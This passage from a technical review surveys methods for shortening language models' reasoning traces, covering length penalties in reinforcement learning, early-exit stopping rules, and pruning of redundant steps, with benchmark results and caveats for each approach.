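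A correct rollout of 8,000 tokens gets a reward of 0.9 when λ is 0.1 and 0.5 when λ is 0.5. A wrong rollout gets −1 whatever its length, so the penalty doesn't train the model to shorten wrong rollouts. The "max" in the formula removes the textbook method's bonus for each token under the target, a bonus that could encourage very short answers.

The experiments compared this adjustable price with a constant one, using two models and four sets of competition mathematics problems. The results show average accuracy, with the average number of tokens in brackets:

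| Model and target | Before training | Constant λ | Adjustable λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 4,000 tokens | 33.1% (15,727) | 31.5% (6,635) | 33.9% (5,873) |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 12,000 tokens | 75.5% (19,553) | 73.5% (15,953) | 74.6% (14,428) |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 8,000 tokens | 75.5% (19,553) | 69.9% (12,072) | 70.1% (12,042) |

The adjustable penalty did better than the constant one for the smaller model, and for the larger model with a target of 12,000 tokens. When the larger model's target was 8,000 tokens, the two penalties performed almost the same, and accuracy fell by more than 5 points with either. The paper's headline reduction of 60% holds only for the smaller model. The comparison tested only one constant value in each case, so a better-tuned constant might close some of the gap.

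### Penalising some steps more than others

SWAP, the method of Li, Li and colleagues, puts most of the penalty on the steps that contribute least. It divides each trace into at most 25 steps of about 350 tokens. After each step, it calculates the log-probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, and the increase is that step's gain, g. A correct rollout that is longer than the median correct one receives a total penalty of

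P = λ × (length − median) / median

In SWAP, λ is fixed at 1. Each step's share of the penalty is proportional to exp(−g / τ), where g is the step's gain and τ controls how sharply the shares differ. For example, a 6,000-token rollout has a total penalty of 0.5 when the median length is 4,000. If its three steps have gains of 2, 0 and 0, and τ is 1, the useful step receives about 0.03 of the penalty and the other two about 0.23 each. Steps that raise the model's confidence above its previous high also earn a reward.

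Across five sets of mathematics problems, SWAP shortened the responses of the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model by 64% and raised its accuracy from 47.7% to 53.4%. For the 7-billion-parameter version, length fell by 51% and accuracy rose from 64.2% to 66.8%. Tests of the smaller model with parts of the method removed show where the improvement came from:

| Version | Accuracy | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
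| Before training | 47.7% | 9,775 |
| One penalty for the whole rollout, no step rewards | 48.6% | 4,251 |
| Step rewards, no length penalty | 52.5% | 5,726 |
| Step rewards, penalty spread evenly | 53.4% | 4,676 |
| Full method | 53.4% | 3,486 |

Most of the accuracy gain came without any length penalty. Compared with spreading the penalty evenly, directing it at low-value steps saved another 25% of the tokens without changing accuracy.

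Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Step-GRPO*, count steps instead of tokens. A new step begins at a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". The main part of the reward is

reward = correct × (1 − 0.5 × tanh((steps − mean) / mean))

The mean includes only correct rollouts, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. If correct rollouts average 10 steps, one with 5 steps gets a reward of about 1.23 and one with 20 gets about 0.62.

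Step-GRPO also changes how the model produces its rollouts. At each of these words, the software prompts the model for a provisional answer. If the model is confident enough, the rollout ends there, so training includes short solutions that the model might not have written on its own. Without this early stopping, average accuracy on three test sets fell from 76.5% to 74.1%.

Counting words like "Wait" cut token counts by 30% to 32% for Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, even though a model could avoid the words and carry on checking. The 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.1%. The penalty from Kimi k1.5 saved more tokens but lowered that model's accuracy from 79.9% to 78.4%.

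The gain in accuracy is fragile because it depends on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, where the model solved six more of the 60 problems. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, accuracy fell by 6 points. For the smallest model, ordinary GRPO was more accurate than Step-GRPO (66.1% compared with 63.2%) but saved far fewer tokens.

In *PEAR*, Huang, Lu and Zhang (2025) penalise high entropy in the reasoning trace instead of length. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and they found that longer responses tend to have higher entropy. The reward for a correct answer falls when average entropy is higher in the trace than in the final answer. After training on GSM8K alone, three models gave responses 38% to 59% shorter and lost less than 1 point of average accuracy.

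### Whether a simple cap is enough

The simplest alternative to these formulas is to cut rollouts off at a fixed length and give no credit to unfinished ones. With ordinary GRPO, this lowers accuracy. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a cap of 8,192 tokens, and its average accuracy fell from 79.9% to 75.5%.

*DLER* (2025), from NVIDIA, attributes much of the damage to the way the model learns from the cap. It keeps a simple truncation penalty and makes three changes to the training:

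- It scales rewards by their spread across the whole batch, so a problem whose rollouts barely differ does not produce outsized advantages.
- It raises the limit on how much a single update can increase a token's probability.
- It leaves out problems whose rollouts do not give a balanced signal, such as those that are all correct or all wrong.

NVIDIA's researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-7B this way for 450 steps. On the 2024 AIME, the full recipe recovered all the accuracy lost with batch-wide scaling alone, while still using fewer tokens. This supports the view that better optimisation can make a simple cap work, but does not show that a cap is better than a well-designed penalty.

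Li, Duo and colleagues found the opposite when they cut off rollouts on mastered problems at a target length specific to each problem. Training broke down within 50 steps. Responses got longer on average, and many contained meaningless repetition. The difference may be because their cut-off was tied much more closely to the model's own typical length than a fixed cap is.

Training details can also shorten responses and lower accuracy, even without a length penalty. In an early run on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Nohara and colleagues made several updates from each batch of rollouts, so the later updates trained on text from an outdated version of the model. Response length and test scores both declined. With one update per batch, length grew and scores held steady.

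### Small models and mathematics

Most of this evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The largest model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. The biggest reductions in trace length came from small models with especially long traces, and LEASH and SWAP both shortened traces less on their larger models. SWAP's accuracy gain also shrank, from 5.7 points to 2.6. It is therefore unclear how much these methods would help the much larger models that most people use.

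Almost all the training used mathematics problems, though Yuan and colleagues' logic problems are an exception. Several groups tested their models on other subjects, and responses usually got shorter there too.

Some of the improvements on other subjects may occur only because more responses finish within the token limit. LEASH raised the smaller model's GPQA score from 17.2% to 22.7%, which is still below the 25% expected from random guessing among the test's four options. The original model must often have failed to give a usable answer, perhaps because it ran out of tokens. Li, Duo and colleagues found a clearer case in programming, where accuracy rose by 3.7 points as responses became 32% shorter. About 18% of the responses had previously exceeded the limit and now fit within it.

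### The most accurate length

If short traces lose necessary steps and long ones also hurt accuracy, accuracy should be highest at a length in between. Nohara and colleagues tested this by training three models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters with several kinds of length control at different strengths. They kept the rest of the training the same and tested all three models on mathematics and one on programming as well.

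In many cases, accuracy rose with average response length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. On the 2024 AIME, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, compared with 19.5% and more than 12,000 tokens without a length penalty. Doubling the 1.5-billion-parameter model's response limit to 64,000 tokens did not remove the pattern, so running out of space was not the only reason long responses failed.

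Yet the model's most frequent answer to each problem kept getting more accurate as responses became longer. Both can be true because longer traces can make the right answer more common than any single wrong one while also spreading more attempts across different wrong answers.

Suppose a model attempts two problems ten times each. With medium-length traces, it solves problem A nine times and problem B four times, and five of its other attempts at B give the same wrong answer. With long traces, it solves A seven times and B five times, and its wrong answers are all different. The share of correct attempts falls from 65% to 60%, but the most common answer is now right for both problems instead of only A.

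The best length therefore depends on how people use the model. Traces near the accuracy peak work best for a single answer, but longer ones can help when someone samples many answers and takes the most common one, though this uses more compute.

The length at which accuracy peaks also depends on how hard the problems are. On the 2025 AIME, the hardest of the mathematics sets, two of the models kept improving as their responses got longer. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 27.4% to 35.6%, and Qwen3-4B-Base from 13.3% to 21.5%. A penalty that brings a model closer to the best length for easier problems can still make its traces too short for harder ones.

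## Stopping the trace early

Unlike a length penalty, which changes the model through further training, early exit leaves the model unchanged. Software monitors the trace as the model writes it, ends it once the model seems ready to answer, and asks for the answer. A developer can add early exit to an existing model and switch it off for any request. The main difficulty is judging when the model is ready to answer.

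### The case for early exit

Models often have the answer long before they stop reasoning. In *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2025) let a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model finish its traces, then split each trace at words such as "Wait". They kept only the first 20% to 90% of the pieces and asked the model for an answer. On the 2024 AIME, about 75% of the problems had at least one cut-off point that led to the right answer, and 36.7% had one in the first half of the trace. The model solved a few problems only when its trace was cut short. Of the problems it solved with its full trace, it still solved 60.8% on MATH500 and 35.1% on GPQA with only the first fifth of the pieces.

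Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex*, found a similar gap in DeepSeek-R1 on problems from the AMC, an easier exam than the AIME. The model wrote a median of 2,700 tokens per problem, but when prompted for an answer, it could typically give the right one after 830.

Both experiments used the answer key to find the best place to stop, which a practical method cannot do.

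### The general procedure

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, describe a procedure that most methods share:

1. The model writes its trace until it reaches a checkpoint, such as the word "Wait", a paragraph break or every 64th token.
2. The software runs a test of readiness, which usually produces a score.
3. A stopping rule compares the score with a threshold. If the score is too low, the software discards any text the test produced and the model continues its trace.
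4. If the score is high enough, the software inserts the end-of-thinking token, the marker that normally separates the trace from the answer.
5. The model writes its answer from the shortened trace.

In the trace about the discounted jacket, the model has the wrong price, 75 dollars, when it writes "Wait" and the right price, 80 dollars, when it writes "Check". A good test would let the trace continue at "Wait" and end it at "Check".

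The simplest method is a fixed budget. The software inserts the end-of-thinking token when the trace reaches a set number of tokens, without testing whether the model needs to reason further. This adds no computation but ignores the problem's difficulty. A budget of 4,000 tokens saves nothing on a 3,000-token trace that needed only 500, and it stops too early on a 10,000-token trace that needed 9,000.

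### Confidence in a trial answer

DEER, the method that Yang, Si and colleagues propose, tests readiness by asking for a trial answer, as Step-GRPO does during training. Its checkpoints are also words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". At each one, the software replaces the word with a prompt for the final answer. It then calculates a confidence score:

C = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

where n is the number of tokens in the trial answer and pᵢ is the probability of the most likely token at position i. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and the probabilities for a three-token answer are 0.99, 0.97 and 0.71. The confidence is 0.89, so the software deletes the trial answer and the model goes on reasoning. If the next trial gives 0.99, 0.99 and 0.96, the confidence is 0.98 and the trace ends.

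Yang, Si and colleagues tested DEER on four DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using three sets of mathematics problems and GPQA. Responses became 30% to 43% shorter, and average accuracy rose by 1.7 to 5.7 points. In the final version of the paper (2026), they extended the tests to 11 models and 10 benchmarks, and reported traces 19% to 80% shorter with accuracy gains of 0.3% to 5%.

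Some of the early gain probably came from a tight token limit. Without DEER, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 26.7% on the 2024 AIME with an average of 3,787 tokens. In Arora and Zanette's tests, the same model used more than three times as many tokens and scored about twice as high. Many of the attempts without DEER must therefore have hit the limit before finishing.

Qwen3 models tend to be too confident in their trial answers, so DEER adds a second condition for them: the model must also produce the end-of-thinking token itself after the trial answer. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) tests the two conditions separately on MATH500 and finds that the token is a better guide than the confidence score, perhaps because the model learned in training when to produce it.

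Deciding when to stop may not require a full trial answer. *EAT* (2025) inserts the end-of-thinking token and measures the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token. On four sets of questions, this entropy fell and levelled off at about the point where accuracy stopped improving.

### Agreement among trial answers

Dynasor, the system that Fu and colleagues built, looks for an answer that has stopped changing. At regular intervals, for example every 64 tokens, it adds the words "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and a prompt for the final answer. It records the reply, removes the added text and lets the trace continue. The score is the share of the last w replies that match the latest one:

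Cₖ = (number of the last w answers equal to answer k) / w

If the last four answers are 75, 80, 80 and 80, the score is 0.75. With a threshold of 1, the model would have to answer 80 once more before the trace could end. Dynasor ignores replies that contain words such as "wait" or "hmm", which suggest uncertainty.

On three sets of mathematics problems, Dynasor saved 11% to 29% of the tokens at the same accuracy. Hao AI Lab, the research group behind Dynasor, reports that it saved 53% on the tenth of MATH500 problems with the largest reductions. With the full-size DeepSeek-R1, it saved 24% on the AMC and 12% on the harder AIME.

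Fu and colleagues also prove that if enough successive answers agree, the model would probably have given the same answer at the end of its full trace. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities eventually stabilize. It concerns only whether the answer is stable, so it doesn't rule out a model settling on a wrong answer too soon and repeating it many times.

### Classifiers that read hidden states

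Trial answers take extra tokens. A classifier can avoid these tokens by using the hidden states, the vectors that the network already computes as it writes. *Thought calibration* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trains a linear probe, a classifier that converts a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state into a probability.

The probe's training data came from cutting traces off after each step and having the model answer. Each step's label records whether that answer matched the one from the full trace. The probe receives the average of each step's final-layer vectors, compressed to 256 numbers. The software averages the probe's predictions over ten steps, so a single high score cannot end the trace.

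The threshold is then set on a separate set of problems, the calibration set, using a statistical procedure called Learn then Test. The user chooses an acceptable error rate, and the procedure looks for the lowest threshold that keeps the error rate below that level with high probability. The guarantee holds only if later questions resemble those in the calibration set.

In one trace, the model had to find the remainder when a large number is divided by 1,000. When it first reached the right answer, at step 38 of 48, the probe's predicted probability jumped from 0.34 to 0.72. The probability fell to 0.48 as the model rechecked its work, then rose to 0.99 when the model reached the same answer again at step 41.

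On difficult questions from the same collection as the training data, Thought Calibration removed up to 60% of the thinking tokens with little effect on accuracy, although the test set had only 50 questions. On AIME, GPQA and MATH500, it removed at most 20%, and on MATH500 it did no better than a fixed budget. Wu, Zhou and colleagues also trained a probe to predict whether the answer was correct. It was overconfident, partly because some problems stay unsolved however long the model reasons. The probe for agreement can also stop the traces on those problems, and it tended to stop them first.

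*SpecExit* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) builds its classifier into speculative decoding, a common way to speed up language models. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them all at once. *SpecExit* adds three outputs to the draft model: confidence, progress through the trace and the number of thinking tokens remaining. It trains these outputs on traces cut at the earliest paragraph that still led to the original answer. When the smoothed predictions pass their thresholds, the trace ends at the next paragraph break.

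Testing whether to stop can take more time than it saves. On GSM8K with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, DEER used 32% fewer tokens than full thinking but took 48% longer, because it kept stopping to generate trial answers. SpecExit used 54% fewer tokens and took about half as long as full thinking, while accuracy fell from 95.3% to 93.8%. On the harder AIME problems, it used only 9% fewer tokens.

### Ten methods on the same traces

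Each of these papers uses its own models, problems and token limits. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues compared ten methods under the same conditions. They used five open models: Gemma 4 E4B, Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B, a DeepSeek-trained version of Qwen3-8B, and gpt-oss-20b at high effort. The eight benchmarks cover mathematics, science and general knowledge, programming, and factual accuracy. The comparison did not include SpecExit.

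Nguyen and colleagues first had each model write a full trace for every question, up to 32,000 tokens. They then replayed the trace to each method, revealing only the text up to the current checkpoint. When a method stopped the trace, the model wrote a new answer from that point. Because all the methods used the same traces, differences between their results could not come from chance differences between traces. Each method's token count includes the thinking, the answer and all tests.

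For comparison, they also tested a set of fixed budgets and built an oracle, a hypothetical method that uses the answer key. For each question, it picks the smallest of these budgets that produced a correct answer.

Their score, Target-Integrated Token Efficiency (TITE), multiplies two numbers:

TITE = G × E

G is the share of the accuracy gap between no thinking and the oracle that the method closes, from 0 to 1. E is the oracle's token cost divided by the method's, with a maximum of 1. On mathematics and science, gpt-oss-20b scored 38.1% without thinking, 77.3% with DEER and 89.4% with the oracle, so for DEER

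G = (77.3 − 38.1) / (89.4 − 38.1) = 0.76

DEER's TITE was 0.381, which implies that it used about twice as many tokens as the oracle. The ratio is approximate because the published figures are averages over several benchmarks.

The results for gpt-oss-20b show accuracy, with TITE in brackets. PUMA, the method from *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, combines trial answers with information from the preceding trace.

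| Method | Mathematics and science | Code | Factual questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No thinking | 38.1% | 38.5% | 53.6% |
| Full thinking | 82.4% | 51.0% | 61.1% |
| Oracle | 89.4% | 62.4% | 70.3% |
| DEER | 77.3% (0.381) | 52.8% (0.074) | 59.4% (0.095) |
| Dynasor | 70.9% (0.286) | not compared | 61.0% (0.068) |
| PUMA | 79.9% (0.278) | not compared | 60.5% (0.110) |
| Thought Calibration | 66.1% (0.216) | 45.8% (0.104) | 60.2% (0.119) |

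On mathematics and science, DEER lowered the accuracy of all five models by 2 to 12 points, and Dynasor lowered it by 3 to 28 points. Thought Calibration did worst of the three. With it, Qwen3.5-4B scored 30.8%, compared with 46.9% without thinking.

These losses are much larger than the original papers suggest. Nguyen and colleagues used default settings for the methods that need no training and retrained Thought Calibration on their own data, so better tuning might recover some accuracy. The most common failure was stopping too early, which stricter thresholds would reduce, but they would use more tokens.

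Only one method consistently kept full accuracy on mathematics and science, and it seemed to stop traces very rarely. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* tracks words that express uncertainty to end traces when a question is ambiguous or has no proper answer, but most benchmark questions are clear and answerable. With gpt-oss-20b, the method matched the 82.4% accuracy of full thinking, but its TITE was only 0.191.

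TITE can also give a high score to an efficient method that is much less accurate than full thinking. With Gemma 4, the highest TITE score on mathematics and science (0.406) went to a rule that stops when enough of the other methods agree. Its accuracy was 45.8%, compared with 59.0% for full thinking.

Programming is difficult for methods that use trial answers. The first 20 tokens of a program are usually imports and function declarations, which a model can write confidently before it has solved the problem. Nguyen and colleagues allowed longer trial answers for code and left out Dynasor and PUMA because those two methods would have had to write and compare whole programs. DEER slightly raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy but lowered Qwen3.5-9B's from 53.0% to 44.5%.

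On factual questions, full thinking raised accuracy only a little, so early exit had little gain to preserve. Some early-exit methods still did worse than no thinking. Qwen3.5-4B scored 52.4% when it answered directly, 56.9% with full thinking and 46.5% with DEER.

### How much the oracle could really save

The oracle was more accurate than full thinking for every model and used fewer tokens. But the oracle benefits from lucky guesses, so this result doesn't show that a better stopping rule could do the same. On a yes-or-no question, a model that guesses independently at four budgets will be right at least once 94% of the time, which counts as a success for the oracle. The real effect is smaller because answers from the same trace are not independent, but lucky guesses still make the oracle's accuracy too high to serve as a target.

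A more realistic goal is to match full thinking with fewer tokens. A further test by Nguyen and colleagues suggests this is possible in mathematics. For each correct answer one method reached, they checked the answers other methods got by stopping later in the same trace. For gpt-oss-20b, only 0.8% of the later answers were wrong on the 2026 AIME and 3.6% on MATH500, so most of the early correct answers were stable and the model gained little by reasoning further.

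Reversals were more common in other subjects. The later answers from gpt-oss-20b were wrong 13.3% of the time on GPQA and 10.1% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. For the DeepSeek-trained Qwen3-8B, the rate reached 20.6% on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up information.

Some reversals are just noise, since a model can give different answers from the same text. To separate noise from real drops in accuracy, Nguyen and colleagues picked random points along a sample of traces and generated eight answers at each. They then compared the drops between earlier and later points with those chance would produce if accuracy never really fell. The average drop was 1.2 percentage points larger than expected by chance, and 3.6 points larger for gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA. Accuracy still rose with more reasoning on average. But the drops are a problem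 for methods that search for the shortest sufficient trace by repeatedly halving it, because these methods assume that a right answer stays right as the trace continues.

### Choosing between a budget and a learned rule

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, compared a learned stopping rule against a fixed reasoning budget on four models and five benchmarks. They held both methods to the same limit on the share of questions that a model gets right with full reasoning but wrong when stopped early.

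Neither the learned rule nor the fixed budget was always better. With a limit of 5%, the learned rule saved 10 to 17 percentage points more tokens on mathematics problems with Qwen3, but fewer on average on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. In 8 of 15 settings, the method that saved more tokens depended on the limit. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend testing both on a sample of the questions the model will receive.

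The sample used to calibrate a stopping rule has to come from the task where the rule will be used. Rules calibrated on one task and used on another exceeded the error limit in 18 of 44 cases. Recalibrating on the new task brought errors back within the limit.

### Reasoning that continues after the stop

Inserting the end-of-thinking token does not always stop the model from reasoning. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, tested DEER and Dynasor on four models and five benchmarks. They looked for responses in which the model later produced a second end-of-thinking token, a sign that it had kept reasoning where the answer should have been. With QwQ-32B, the second token appeared in 34% of responses under DEER and 23% under Dynasor. With Qwen3-14B, it appeared in less than 3%.

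Koh and colleagues looked more closely at DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on MATH500 and found that the problem never appeared when the model ended its own trace. It became more common as DEER removed more of the trace, reaching about 40% when DEER cut at least nine-tenths. On the eight AIME questions where it occurred, the model wrote a median of 4,674 tokens before the second end-of-thinking token and 463 after it. Counting only the tokens in the official trace would make this hidden reasoning look like a saving.

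The extra reasoning seems to occur partly because the model gives the inserted token too little weight in attention. When Koh and colleagues raised that weight, the extra reasoning became much rarer. But on the 99 MATH500 problems where it had occurred, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8%, so the extra reasoning had probably led to correct answers on some traces that DEER ended too soon. Accuracy rose on the other 401 problems, and overall accuracy barely changed.

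Nguyen and colleagues used a looser test that also counts words such as "wait", "hmm" and "actually" in the answer, and found similar differences between models. Qwen3.5-4B continued reasoning after nearly half of its earliest exits, while gpt-oss-20b almost never did. The test may overcount these cases, since an ordinary answer can contain "actually".

### Correct answers with weaker support

A model can also give the right answer before its trace has justified it. Nguyen and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, rate how well each trace supported the answer, on a scale from 10 to 100. For correct answers from gpt-oss-20b on GPQA, the average rating was 85 with full thinking and 66 when DEER stopped the trace early. On code, DEER lowered the average by only about 6 points. TERMINATOR, a method with a larger trained classifier, lowered it by 60 points on the same GPQA test.

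Early exit made incomplete derivations more common, but they also occurred in full traces. Among all the poorly rated outputs, the judge attributed the rating to an incomplete derivation in 36% of those with full thinking and 39% of those with DEER.

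## Removing redundant steps from written traces

Early exit can only remove the end of a trace, but redundant text, such as an abandoned approach or a repeated calculation, can also appear in the middle. A length penalty discourages such text without identifying it, while pruning methods try to identify it. If developers can tell which steps matter, they can fine-tune the model (train it further) on traces that contain only those steps, and they can inspect the edited traces before training.

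### From a full trace to a training example

Most pruning methods follow a similar procedure:

1. The model writes traces for problems with known answers.
2. Software discards the traces that led to wrong answers.
3. The software divides each remaining trace into tokens or steps and scores them.
4. It deletes the tokens or steps with the lowest scores.
5. It gives the model the question and the shortened trace, and keeps the example only if the model still answers correctly.
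6. Fine-tuning teaches the model to write the shortened trace itself.

Some methods leave out the fifth stage. The trace about the discounted jacket shows what the editing does:

| Version | Trace |
| --- | --- |
| Original | The jacket costs 60 dollars now. 25% of 60 is 15, so the full price was 75. Wait, the discount came off the full price, not off the 60. So 60 is 75% of the full price, and 60 / 0.75 = 80. Check: 25% of 80 is 20, and 80 − 20 = 60. The full price was 80 dollars. |
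| Some tokens deleted | jacket 60 now. 25% 60 15, full price 75. Wait, discount off full price, not 60. 60 75% full price, 60 / 0.75 = 80. Check: 25% 80 20, 80 − 20 = 60. full price 80. |
| Some steps deleted | So 60 is 75% of the full price, and 60 / 0.75 = 80. The full price was 80 dollars. |

Deleting whole steps shortens a trace more than deleting tokens within steps, which keeps every step, including mistakes. But it also removes mistakes along with their corrections and checks. The remaining solutions appear to have been right the first time, so a model trained on them doesn't learn how to recover from an error.

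### Scoring tokens by importance

*TokenSkip* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores individual tokens. Each token's score is the probability that it is important, as estimated by LLMLingua-2, a small language model trained on GPT-4's judgements of which words in a text are important. Numbers and equations tend to score high, while connecting words such as "so" and "since" tend to score low.

For each training example, the software picks a share of tokens to keep, from 50% to 100%, and writes that share after the question. After training, the user can choose the share. Fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model took about two and a half hours on two consumer graphics cards.

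The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct show accuracy, with the average number of tokens in brackets:

| Share of tokens to keep | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 86.2% (213) | 48.6% (503) |
| 90% | 86.1% (198) | 47.8% (448) |
| 70% | 82.5% (150) | 46.7% (349) |
| 50% | 78.2% (113) | 40.2% (292) |

Part of the accuracy loss on MATH-500 occurred because Xia and colleagues lowered the response limit along with the share of tokens kept. With the original limit, the model's accuracy rose 1.3 to 2.6 points above its starting level at shares of 70% to 90%. A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, lost less than 0.4 points on GSM8K while its traces shrank from 313 to 181 tokens.

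None of these models writes long traces. *Making Slow Thinking Faster* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) compared compression methods on one that does. On the 2024 AIME, TokenSkip cut the number of tokens by 27.5%, but accuracy fell by about 12 points.

### Scoring steps by their effect on the answer

A more direct score measures how much the model's confidence in the right answer drops when a step is missing:

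importance = p(answer | full trace) − p(answer | trace without the step)

If deleting a check lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.97, the check's importance is only 0.01. SWAP's gain, by contrast, does not depend on the text after the step.

*LIMOPro* (2025) applies a score of this kind only to steps that verify a result, try a second method or correct an error, and keeps every step that moves the solution forward. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes a stricter procedure that tries to keep only steps that are necessary and together sufficient for the right answer.

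Training on pruned traces can require very little data. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model on 300 pruned traces cut its reasoning tokens by 66% on new MATH problems. TokenSkip reduced them only modestly in the same test.

### Scoring steps by entropy

Li, Zhong and colleagues instead score a step by how predictable it was when the model wrote it. Step entropy is the average entropy of the step's tokens:

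H(step) = (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_M) / M

where M is the number of tokens in the step and Hⱼ is the entropy of the model's prediction for token j. They argue that a step the model could easily predict adds little information. They also prove that the information a step provides about the answer, beyond what all the other steps provide, cannot exceed its total entropy.

On 50 mathematics problems, replacing the lowest-entropy 80% of steps with a skip marker removed about 40% of the tokens without lowering accuracy. Replacing randomly chosen steps began to lower accuracy once 40% of the steps were gone.

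They then fine-tuned DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model on pruned traces and continued with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and skipped steps. On MATH500, the model used 35% fewer tokens, and accuracy fell from 88.2% to 85.0%. On the 2024 AIME, it used 57% fewer tokens, and accuracy fell from 63.3% to 57.1%.

*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) later compared entropy-based selection with random deletion on six models, using mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions. Keeping high-entropy or low-entropy sentences was not significantly better than keeping random ones. With gpt-oss-20b on the 2025 AIME, deleting half or more of the trace at random preserved 78% to 90% of the original accuracy. Keeping the highest-entropy sentences, as Li, Zhong and colleagues recommend, preserved 60% to 89%.

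The two comparisons probably gave different results because Li, Zhong and colleagues deleted equal shares of steps, while the later test kept the number of tokens equal. The low-entropy steps were short, whereas deleting a random 80% of steps removes about 80% of the tokens on average. Random deletion therefore left the model with much less text in the first comparison, so the later test is fairer.

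In the later test, models recovered almost all their accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 10% to 20% of the tokens, mainly numbers, but only when the researchers restored those tokens' hidden states from the full trace. The hidden states carry information from the surrounding text that is lost when only the written tokens are kept.

### Cutting the checks after the answer

*Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) targets only the checking that continues after a trace has reached the right answer, rather than scoring every step. The paper reports that in four large reasoning models, 35% to 42% of the average trace on mathematics problems came after that point.

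Their method, LC-R1, builds the cut into reinforcement learning. A small model finds the first correct answer in each correct rollout, and the software deletes the rest of the trace. Training uses the shortened rollouts and two extra rewards. The first favours short correct rollouts over longer ones for the same problem:

length reward = 1 − length / longest correct length

The second applies only to the end-of-thinking token:

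stopping reward = 1 − shortened trace / original trace

If the correct answer appears after 1,000 tokens of a 4,000-token trace, the stopping reward is 0.75. If the final answer is correct but never appears in the trace, the reward is −1, which discourages the model from stopping before it has solved the problem.

Across seven benchmarks, Cheng and colleagues shortened the responses of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model by 46%, with a relative loss of accuracy of 1.8%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the figures were 52% and 2.1%. Removing each reward in turn shows where the larger model's loss came from:

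| Version | Change in length | Relative change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both rewards | −46% | −1.8% |
| Length reward only | −27% | +0.3% |
| Stopping reward only | −25% | −1.8% |

Rewarding the model for stopping at the answer reduced its accuracy, while rewarding it for being brief overall shortened the traces by a similar amount without reducing accuracy. The differences are small, but they suggest that some of the checks the model made after reaching an answer were useful.

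Fine-tuning a model to imitate traces cut at the first correct answer worked worse. When Cheng and colleagues did this to the 7-billion-parameter model with 5,000 traces, its accuracy on GPQA fell from 46.6% to 39.8% and its responses on that benchmark became longer.

Researchers at Amazon combine rewritten traces with a penalty on later checking. Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues, in *Correct, Concise and Complete*, first fine-tune the model on responses without the summary that usually comes between the trace and the answer. They then use GRPO with the reward

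reward = correct − λ × (tokens after the first correct answer / all tokens)

where λ is 1 and the penalty applies only to correct responses. A 4,000-token response that first reaches the right answer after 3,000 tokens loses 0.25. If the model finds a wrong answer first and then corrects it, the correction costs nothing, because the penalty starts only at the right answer.

On average across seven benchmarks, Qwen3-8B's responses became 28% shorter and its accuracy fell from 69.9% to 68.7%. Qwen3-32B's responses became 40% shorter and its accuracy fell from 74.8% to 72.2%. For the smaller model, removing the summaries shortened responses by 10% without lowering accuracy, so the loss came with the reinforcement learning. Rakotonirina and colleagues note that the trained model checks answers by a second method less often, which may affect its performance.

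### Shortening without training

The simplest alternative is to ask for brevity. In Chain of Draft, a prompting method from 2025, the user tells the model to write at most five words for each step. For the jacket, the steps might be "60 = 75% of price" and "60 / 0.75 = 80".

A general request for brevity often shortens a model's reasoning only slightly. When Xia and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to halve the words in its reasoning, it still used 89% of its original tokens on GSM8K and 94% on MATH-500. Reasoning models can be just as hard to steer. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports that QwQ-32B-Preview used only 3% fewer tokens on the 2024 AIME when the prompt set a token budget.

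Wang and colleagues propose NoWait, which makes it almost impossible for a model to write words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" by setting their scores to a large negative value before the software picks each token. The suppressed words also include ordinary ones such as "but", "check" and "again". The model can still check its work without them. In one example, it noticed and discarded an invalid root of an equation.

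On three sets of mathematics problems, NoWait shortened the responses of three models by 13% to 31%. Changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 6. On the 2025 AIME, QwQ-32B used 31% fewer tokens and its score rose from 66.7% to 68.0%. That exam was not an independent test for QwQ-32B, because Wang and colleagues had chosen the words to suppress from the model's traces on the same problems.

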